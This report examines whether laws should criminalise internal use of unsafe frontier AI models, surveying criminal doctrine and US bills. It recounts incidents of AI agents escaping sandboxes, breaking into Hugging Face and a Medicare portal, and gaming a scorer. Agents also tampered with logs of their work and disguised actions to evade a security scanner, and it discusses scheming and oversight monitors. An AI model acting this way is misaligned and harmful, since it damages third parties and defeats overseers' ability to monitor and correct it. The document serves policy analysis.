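# Internal use of unsafe frontier AI models as a criminal offence

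## What internal use is and why a crime of release does not cover it

Internal use of an AI model means the developer runs it for its own purposes, through its staff or its own automated systems, without offering it to anyone outside. The practice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. Bills often define these models by the amount of computation used in training (more than 10^26 operations). A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Release is a separate event, in which the developer makes the model available to outsiders as a product, through a programming interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

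A criminal offence of deploying an unsafe frontier model would let prosecutors charge a company, and perhaps its managers, for putting a dangerous model to use. But if the offence covers only release, a developer could run such a model on its own work for years without committing the crime.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It argues that the most advanced systems will always exist inside the developer first, and that a growing number may never be released, because a company that automates its own research gains more from keeping a model than from selling it.

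### From training to release

A developer trains a model on text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The resulting weights are stored on the developer's own servers. Staff test what the model can do and how it misbehaves. At some point, often while testing continues, engineers and researchers start using it for their ordinary work. The developer may also try it out as an agent, which means connecting it to tools and letting it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The developer releases the model after all this, or never releases it.

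The model that employees use can differ a good deal from the one that customers later get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that, because in-house users are employees and the company controls the environment, developers often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal systems can also have permissions that customers never get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch new training runs. Without a release date, a developer can keep retraining a model while its staff rely on it, so there may be no single day when testing ends and use begins.

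Outsiders ordinarily gain access to a model only at release, though some receive information about it earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November 2026 that his company had shown benchmark scores for unreleased models to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Sharing scores does not let anyone use the model. But if a developer let an outside safety tester run an unreleased model, a statute that defined release as access by any third party would count that test as a release. Such a statute would discourage outside safety testing while leaving thousands of employees free to use the model all day.

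### Four kinds of internal use

The most familiar kind of internal use is as a tool for employees. Kwon and Casper give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which a company can connect to its private code and infrastructure. Anthropic itself does this on a large scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company now produces code faster than its people can review it.

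Automated AI research goes further, because the model's work feeds into the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and that from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. The Next Web describes a safety research project that nine Claude agents ran in April 2026. Kwon and Casper consider automated research the main reason for outsiders to care about internal use even when every released product is safe, because choices that outsiders can't examine determine which products exist later and how soon.

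In an agent pilot, the developer gives agents real tools and watches what they do. Pilots pose a problem for lawmakers because the developer can truthfully call them tests. OpenAI was running a security test of this kind in July 2026 when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the intrusion (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

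The hardest kind of internal use to classify is running an unreleased model behind a public product. The nearest documented case is Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. Elon Musk wrote that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", over 100 million a day, to match users with content. Kwon and Casper list this among their examples of internal use. The example is only approximate, because they do not claim that this version was unreleased and xAI does offer Grok to the public. But the same arrangement would work just as well with a model that no outsider had ever queried. Users of X would see the results of its choices every day but could not test it.

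### How much of it there is

The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rated its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or higher. At AL3, the model does large pieces of a job under close human direction. Anthropic places none of the work it measured at AL5.

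About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks their actions before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

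These figures are self-reported and deserve some caution. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two weaknesses that the company concedes: developers share no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems may end up grading work that AI systems produced. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of staff's use of models. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

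METR, an outside assessor, has studied a related question, how much faster the company's models are improving. It spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI assistance explained much of the gain. The estimate does not confirm the 26 percent, and METR warned that progress on messier work might be slower. Readers also cannot retrace most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers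 speed up.

Commenting on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the chart includes unreleased models' scores. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) So some of the most capable models are unreleased, and a crime of release would not cover them.

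### How a criminal offence is assembled

An offence is a list of facts that a prosecutor must prove, with a rule about who can be guilty and what sentence follows. The first is the prohibited act, or *actus reus*. Most serious crimes also require a mental state, or *mens rea*, which is what the accused knew, intended or disregarded. Many require certain circumstances too, for instance that the goods were for sale. If the prosecutor fails to prove any one of the required facts, the accused is acquitted, however strong the rest of the case.

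Strict liability does not require a mental state for at least one of these facts. The leading American example is food and drug law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a small drug wholesaler, the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, had bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Some of the shipments were mislabelled and one was adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Joseph Dotterweich, its president and general manager. The statute prohibited introducing such drugs into interstate commerce, whether or not the accused was aware of any wrongdoing. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, holding that guilt extended to everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws".

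The majority reasoned that Congress had put the risk of an innocent mistake on drug dealers because they, unlike the public, at least have the opportunity to find out what is in the bottle. Justice Murphy dissented. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments or took part in them, and Murphy argued that guilt is personal unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. Both arguments apply fairly easily to AI. A developer, unlike the public, can test its model, but the chief executive of a large developer may know little about what a given team runs on a given day.

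In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much bigger company, Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Federal inspectors had warned its president, John Park, about insanitary conditions at the Philadelphia warehouse in 1970. They then found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and 1972. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on five counts and the judge fined him $50 on each, although the law allowed up to a year in prison for a first offence.

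An appeals court threw out the conviction because the jury could convict without finding any "wrongful action" by Park himself. The Supreme Court restored it, holding that a prosecutor makes out a case by showing that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Under this rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer may still produce evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

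The majority wrote that the test "imports some measure of blameworthiness". Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed with the standard, which he described as the language of negligence. He objected to the trial judge's instructions, which in his view amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they thought he was guilty. The doctrine therefore does not make an executive a criminal merely for holding the title, though on Stewart's account little stopped the jury in this case from reasoning that way.

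### What a crime of release leaves out

A legislature could borrow this whole apparatus and make it an offence to release an unsafe frontier model, with strict liability and with responsible officers among the accused. None of the four kinds of internal use would be criminal under that offence. Engineers who write code with an unreleased model are inside the company, and so are the agents that run its research. No outsider receives the model in a pilot, even one that goes badly wrong. A prosecutor would have a slightly stronger case over a product that runs on a hidden model, since the public does receive something. But the public receives only output, such as a ranked list of posts, and a court that took "release" to mean access to the model would have to acquit.

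Harsher liability rules do not make a crime of release cover internal use. Under strict liability, the prosecutor need not prove what the accused knew, and the responsible officer doctrine allows more people to be charged. But both still require that somebody has committed the prohibited act, which here is release.

The two cases concerned goods in commerce. In *Park*, the food was still in Acme's own building and no customer had bought it, which shows that criminal law can reach inside a company's premises and punish conduct before any sale. The rodents were a federal crime because the company was holding the food for sale after shipment in interstate commerce, a circumstance specified in the statute. A model awaiting launch somewhat resembles that food, but a model the developer never intends to sell does not. To cover a model of the second kind, a drafter has to prohibit the use itself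 or attach the crime to some circumstance other than sale. Whether the word "deploy" does this depends on how each bill defines it.

It is unclear whether any criminal law now in force covers the four uses as such. Kwon and Casper reviewed the main frontier AI rules as they stood in January 2026: the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, the enacted statutes of California and New York, and one federal bill. They found duties to assess risks, report incidents and disclose information, some of which extend to internal use. They did not search criminal codes, however, so their review cannot rule out such an offence. General criminal law also applies inside an AI company. If staff used an internal model to break into a computer, or recklessly caused a death with it, prosecutors could charge the intrusion or the killing. They would have to prove the act and mental state of that crime,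 and running an unsafe model would not be enough by itself.

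## How a model that was never released can cause harm

Making it a crime simply to run an unsafe model is worthwhile only if the model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that it could, but they were mostly forecasting. They mainly warned that a developer might lose control of a model it uses in-house, or might quietly use one to gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Since then, developers have admitted to several incidents in which their own agents broke into other people's systems. The evidence for the other routes to harm is much weaker.

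### Agents that act on outside systems

An agent can harm outsiders who have no access to it. To do so, it needs a task, tools and an internet connection, which the developer may have provided on purpose or left open by mistake. The risk arises when the agent can't finish the task by permitted means and tries others.

In the mildest of the 2026 cases, OpenAI was evaluating a model built to work alone for very long periods, using a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barriers to outside access, then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry,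 but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, also used the method.

The damage was minor and fell on OpenAI, which lost control of its own research result. After this and similar incidents, the company paused internal deployment of the model, rebuilt the monitoring and restored limited access. It disclosed this on July 20, 2026, and said that access had resumed several weeks earlier, but gave no dates for the post, its discovery or the pause.

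OpenAI also connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face on July 20. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on July 8, when agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran their own commands on 41 servers, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

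Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on July 19 started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

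Two models were involved, both under evaluation. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that customers could buy, but the copies being evaluated ran with reduced safeguards.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found that about 1,200 agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. A flaw in the test had given many agents tasks with no solution, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. That search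 led to the attack, which the investigators concluded served mainly to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators handed much of the review's reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI set the terms of the review and confined it to roughly the week of the breach, so it did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

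As early as May, agents in training runs were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents misbehaving in the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the affected system offline on July 5, after an outage, and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before the escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not understand how significant the messages were.

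The Australian case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing past runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the public announcement on September 24, when the prime minister complained about the delay.

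OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But OpenAI's first account was incomplete. Its September email reported no evidence of access to credentials, whereas its later apology, quoted at length in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says that the agent did retrieve credentials. Gibson's extracts also describe the model as experimental and not meant for release. The apology itself, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the unauthorised access happened during "internal training and evaluation".

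Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, but it does not seem to have volunteered information about every episode. Fortune describes agents that filled pages of a German wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Researchers who studied the site inferred that OpenAI had found out about the activity, because it stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to the company visited the site.

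On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the break-ins to wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

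The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two other cases alongside Anthropic's. In one, Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. In the other, an Anthropic model being tested by the British government's AI Security Institute created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The developer did not approve it. OpenAI has reported incidents with its own models in tests run by the same institute and by a contractor, Irregular. Such accidents can therefore happen on an outside evaluator's premises as well as the AI company's.

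These incidents show that an unreleased model can harm third parties, which was still debatable in 2025. None came close to the threshold for catastrophe in several American bills (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), so they don't show that such a model can cause one. Every break-in described above happened during training or evaluation rather than everyday work, so the offence would not cover them if it had a broad exemption for research and testing.

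### Undermining the developer's oversight

A developer controls an internal model largely by having staff and automated monitors check records of what the model did and step in if something looks wrong. If the model can falsify those records or evade the monitors, the developer may keep using it for important work, believing it is safe.

Some of this has already happened. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July test extensively researched how to alter or delete the records of their own work. In about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated, the agents succeeded in places, always on a small scale. They mistakenly assumed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers in the approved way. They were trying to deceive a grading program, and there was no sign of a plan to deceive the company in general. But staff depend on the same records to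 reconstruct an accident, and so would a prosecutor.

OpenAI's post of July 20 describes a smaller example, in which a model working on a problem tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and said in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Each step could look harmless by itself, so OpenAI now has a monitor review the whole course of a long task.

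Stix and colleagues worry more about what they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Such a system would behave well under observation while it gathered access and resources. The 2026 documents do not show a model doing this. The agents broke rules to complete their assigned tasks, and their written reasoning often revealed it. That is mildly reassuring about today's models, but much less so about a model that had learned to keep signs of misconduct out of its reasoning. The known cases are also probably only some of those that occurred. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

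### Flawed models that help build their successors

If a model with an undetected flaw writes training code or prepares training data for new models, it might introduce an error into the code or select data that pass the flaw on to the next model. If it also helps design the safety tests, the tests may miss the problem. Once the new model takes over the research, the staff have more work to check and fewer independent ways to check it.

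In one of the main paths to loss of control in Stix and colleagues' primer, a company uses a model to automate research, or even to replace its safety researchers, without knowing that the model is scheming. They expect competition to make such automation hard to resist, since the company that automates first pulls further ahead.

Anthropic's figure of 26 percent of research and development "led" by Claude indicates that the practice is well under way. The harm is still a prediction, as none of the incidents above involved a model corrupting its successor.

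OpenAI's technical report contains two weaker precedents, both about misconduct in one run making misconduct in a later run easier. The research agents behind the July attack had been in training during the weeks when other agents were exchanging forbidden messages and reaching the internet. After OpenAI closed that channel, they found a new one. The timing suggests that they had learned the habit in training, but doesn't prove it. Then, on July 19, agents running a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of an OpenAI system. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

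### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has in effect released the model, even though the developer never made it available to anyone. The copy runs without the developer's filters and monitors, which stay on the developer's servers. If the stolen version is "helpful-only", it also won't refuse dangerous requests.

None of the incidents above involved stolen weights, and Stix and colleagues exclude misuse from their primer. But the July events give some idea of how exposed a research environment can be. Agents obtained deep access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, including credentials for one of the systems where it stores secrets. OpenAI then moved the affected family of models to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

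The risk of theft is a weaker argument for punishing internal use than it first appears, because a thief can copy a model that nobody is running. The danger comes from how the developer stores the weights. Heavy use adds to the danger by creating more copies and giving more people and agents access to them, but a legislature worried mainly about theft would do better to require good security.

### Capabilities that nobody outside knows of

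The last route can cause harm even if the model works properly. Stix and colleagues imagine a developer whose models speed up AI research so much that the models' own abilities jump, perhaps within a short time, in an internal "intelligence explosion". A few executives and researchers would then control capabilities that no government or rival knew about. Stix and colleagues fear that these people could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

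No one has documented anything like this, but the public depends on developers to learn what their internal models can do. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The same long-running model later figured in OpenAI's account of the GitHub post. OpenAI could have kept the model's abilities secret, and it would have more reason to do so if they were in hacking or political persuasion rather than mathematics.

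A criminal offence based on a model being "unsafe" is poorly suited to this danger, because the model in the scenario may pass every safety test and do exactly what its owners ask. The danger comes from who controls the model and from there being nobody to stop them. Disclosure to a government would address this more directly than a prosecution.

### Would a crime of release drive dangerous models in-house?

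Suppose a legislature punishes only the release of an unsafe model. A developer that finds its new model too dangerous to release can repair it, shelve it or keep using it internally. The law deters release but not internal use. If the model speeds up research or replaces expensive labour, the developer can profit from it in-house without risking prosecution. This is the displacement argument. Stix and colleagues had already described a commercial incentive to hold models back, and such a law would strengthen it.

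A developer that sells a model normally uses it internally as well, so a ban on release creates only some additional internal use, for example when computers that would have served customers run more research agents. The ban also removes the outside scrutiny that comes with release. However, keeping the model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it, and such misuse may be the larger part of the danger if the fear is that someone will use the model to make a weapon.

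Keeping a model in-house protects much less against agents escaping control, and can increase that risk. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the agents in the test ran without them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

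Lost revenue currently limits displacement, but that limit is likely to weaken. Frontier models are expensive to train and run, and a developer that withholds its best one forgoes sales and may lose customers to a rival. A company that depends on customers and investors can't do this indefinitely, but it can keep some of its revenue by selling one model and withholding another. OpenAI did roughly that in July 2026, when it sold GPT-5.6 while running a research model of comparable scale to GPT-5.6 Sol only in-house. The revenue a developer loses this way depends on how much more customers would pay for the withheld model, and the loss matters less as automated research becomes more valuable.

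None of the 2026 incidents is evidence of displacement, since no law had led developers to keep these models in-house. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so making release a crime would not have changed how the company handled it. Cases like this are a better reason than displacement to consider covering internal use, because they don't depend on a guess about how developers would respond to a new law.

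The more serious objection to covering internal use is that trials inside the company make models safer. The best example is OpenAI's account of its long-running model. Limited use by staff exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. If the law had made it a crime to run the model at all until it was safe, OpenAI would have had fewer ways to discover that it was unsafe.

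The account comes from an interested party and gives no numbers for the improvement, but its logic is sound, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do over days of work. Still, a trial protects people only if the developer acts on what it learns. OpenAI paused the long-running model when it misbehaved, but in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack its staff saw agents breaking out of their limits and let the test continue. An offence should distinguish between these two decisions so that it encourages caution instead of punishing it.

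## What US bills count as deployment

American bills define deployment in two ways. Under a third-party test, a developer deploys a model only by giving someone outside the company access to it, so internal use never counts, even if the model is dangerous. Under a use test, the developer's own use can also count, usually with exceptions for training and evaluation.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), three states have comprehensive frontier AI safety laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three now apply the third-party test. But New York's legislature first passed a use test, and in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar rule.

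| Text | Status | Key wording | Does the developer's own use count? | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Fine in proportion to training costs, plus damages |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to third parties | Yes, outside training, development, evaluation and legal compliance | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
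| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | "to make a frontier model available to a third party" | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 53 | Law, signed September 2025 | "to make a frontier model available to a third party" | No | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | "to make a frontier model available to a third party" | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
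| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 | To release, sell or provide access "outside the custody of the developer" | No | $1 million a day |

A company that breaks one of these state laws pays a civil penalty, and its managers do not risk prison or a criminal record.

### Bills that reached the developer's own use

SB 1047's main prohibition did not depend on the word "deploy". According to the official digest in California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer could not use a covered model (the bill's term for a frontier model) for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to compliance with the law. The same clause barred the developer from making the model available for commercial or public use. The clause applied only if there was an unreasonable risk, according to the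 summary of the version sent to Newsom in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024).

The word "exclusively" made the exemption narrow. If engineers used an unreleased model to maintain the company's software while also recording how well it performed, the developer could not have claimed the exemption by calling the work a test, because the work had a second purpose. The word "reasonable" narrowed the exemption further, because a prosecutor or regulator could argue that a test without proper containment was not reasonable. A developer could still use a model internally for any purpose if the risk was acceptable.

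According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could seek damages and the bill's main fine, which was proportional to training costs, if a developer broke the rules and failed to take reasonable care, and harm resulted. The bill that went to Newsom also allowed the fine for a violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a developer could have been fined before its model hurt anyone. A developer whose model posed an unreasonable but not yet imminent risk would have broken the prohibition without facing this fine.

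New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered internal use more directly. The version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use as well as access by third parties. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model. These provisions made it unlawful for a large developer to run a sufficiently dangerous model for its own purposes, even if the developer did not know of the danger.

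The definition also made a large developer's duties start earlier. Before deploying a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If deployment means making a model available to third parties, duties of this kind begin at launch. Under the June 2025 text, they began before staff put the model to ordinary work, which might be months earlier. For violations, the attorney general could seek an injunction as well as a penalty, so a court could have ordered a developer to stop using a model that it had only used internally.

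Under this text, staff who used an unreleased model to write the company's ordinary business software would have been deploying it, as would a company that ran such a model behind a public product. A trial of an AI agent could have been excluded as an evaluation because the text, unlike SB 1047, did not require evaluation to be the only purpose.

It is harder to tell whether automated AI research counted as deployment. The exceptions covered "training or developing the frontier model, evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models", so only the exception for evaluation extended to other models. Read literally, this let a developer use its current model to test a successor, but using the same model to build the successor was deployment. The developer could argue that the successor was just a later version of the same model, and the text had no rule for when a retrained model becomes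 a new one. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a court's reading of "the frontier model" could have decided whether a large part of a company's work was regulated.

Even this text would probably not have covered the 2026 break-ins, since they happened during training or evaluation. A use test covers more than a third-party test, but how much more depends on the use test's exceptions.

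### How New York dropped the use test

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on terms that included later changes to the text, which New York calls chapter amendments. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) says she signed the amending act on March 27, 2026, and New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists the act as chapter 96 of that year's laws.

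The amending act repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It drops the ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk, without an equivalent replacement. The highest penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

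The old wording may briefly have been in force. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which on the dates above was March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. The amending act moved the start to January 1, 2027. The gap hardly matters in practice, but it means that an American state has probably already had a use test for frontier models in force.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes amendments that brought New York closer to California, and most of the new article repeats SB 53 almost word for word. The third-party definition of deployment came with the rest of that text, so it would be a mistake to read the change as a considered decision that internal use should be lawful. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, analysed the amended wording, so their statement that the RAISE Act defines deployment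 by third-party access is correct for the current law but not for the bill that legislators voted on in June.

One prohibition in the amended act does cover internal use. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. Because "deploy" now meant giving outsiders access, the drafters used "operate" to cover a company that runs a model itself.

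However, the condition does not depend on whether the model is safe. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its models. A developer that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company that counts as "large" under the act because its revenue is over $500 million.

The amendment also changed which companies have to comply. The June 2025 text applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. Under the amended text, most duties, including all those on internal use except incident reporting, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California uses the same threshold. A company that is funded by investors and keeps all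 its models in-house might spend billions on training and still have little revenue. Rules on internal use matter most for this kind of company, but it would have been a large developer only under New York's first text.

### Texts that count only access by outsiders

The other states have copied their definition of deployment from California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Under the bill, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception lets an outside safety tester run an unreleased model without triggering the duties that apply at launch, which avoids the worst side effect of defining deployment as third-party access.

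An amendment to Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of deployment but widens the exception to include outsiders who are mainly "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the definitions in the enacted law are close to those in California and New York. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

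The federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, uses a slightly different definition. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a system by releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", which expressly includes an open-source release. The definition contains no exception for outside testers. If a safety group ran the model on its own computers, the model would be outside the developer's custody. If the group used the model through the developer's servers, that access would count as deployment only if "outside the custody" describes the user rather than the model.

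The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system unless its developer takes part. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as $1 million a day. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban is too narrow for the bill's purpose. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, which can cause harm well before release, and the department could demand code, training data and model weights from any covered developer. But the ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. In their reading, a company could refuse to take part and still run a powerful model internally for years without violating the ban.

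A newer federal proposal from the House, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), also uses a third-party test.

### What SB 53 requires for internal use

SB 53 leaves internal use out of its definition of "deploy" but covers it separately, through duties on large frontier developers.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", so the law treats extensive internal use as a separate decision that also needs a review.

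Every three months the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it writes to the office to set another reasonable schedule. New York has copied this duty, but a company there can change the schedule only if the state agrees. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Illinois also makes developers address internal use in their frameworks.

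A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If its published framework includes a promise not to use a model of a certain capability internally without a working monitor, and it then does so, the attorney general can sue. This is the nearest thing in Californian AI law to a sanction for unsafe internal use. Its weakness is that the developer writes the promise, so a cautious developer that promises a lot is exposed to more liability than a careless one that promises little. The developer can also change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest developer in the "large" category, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

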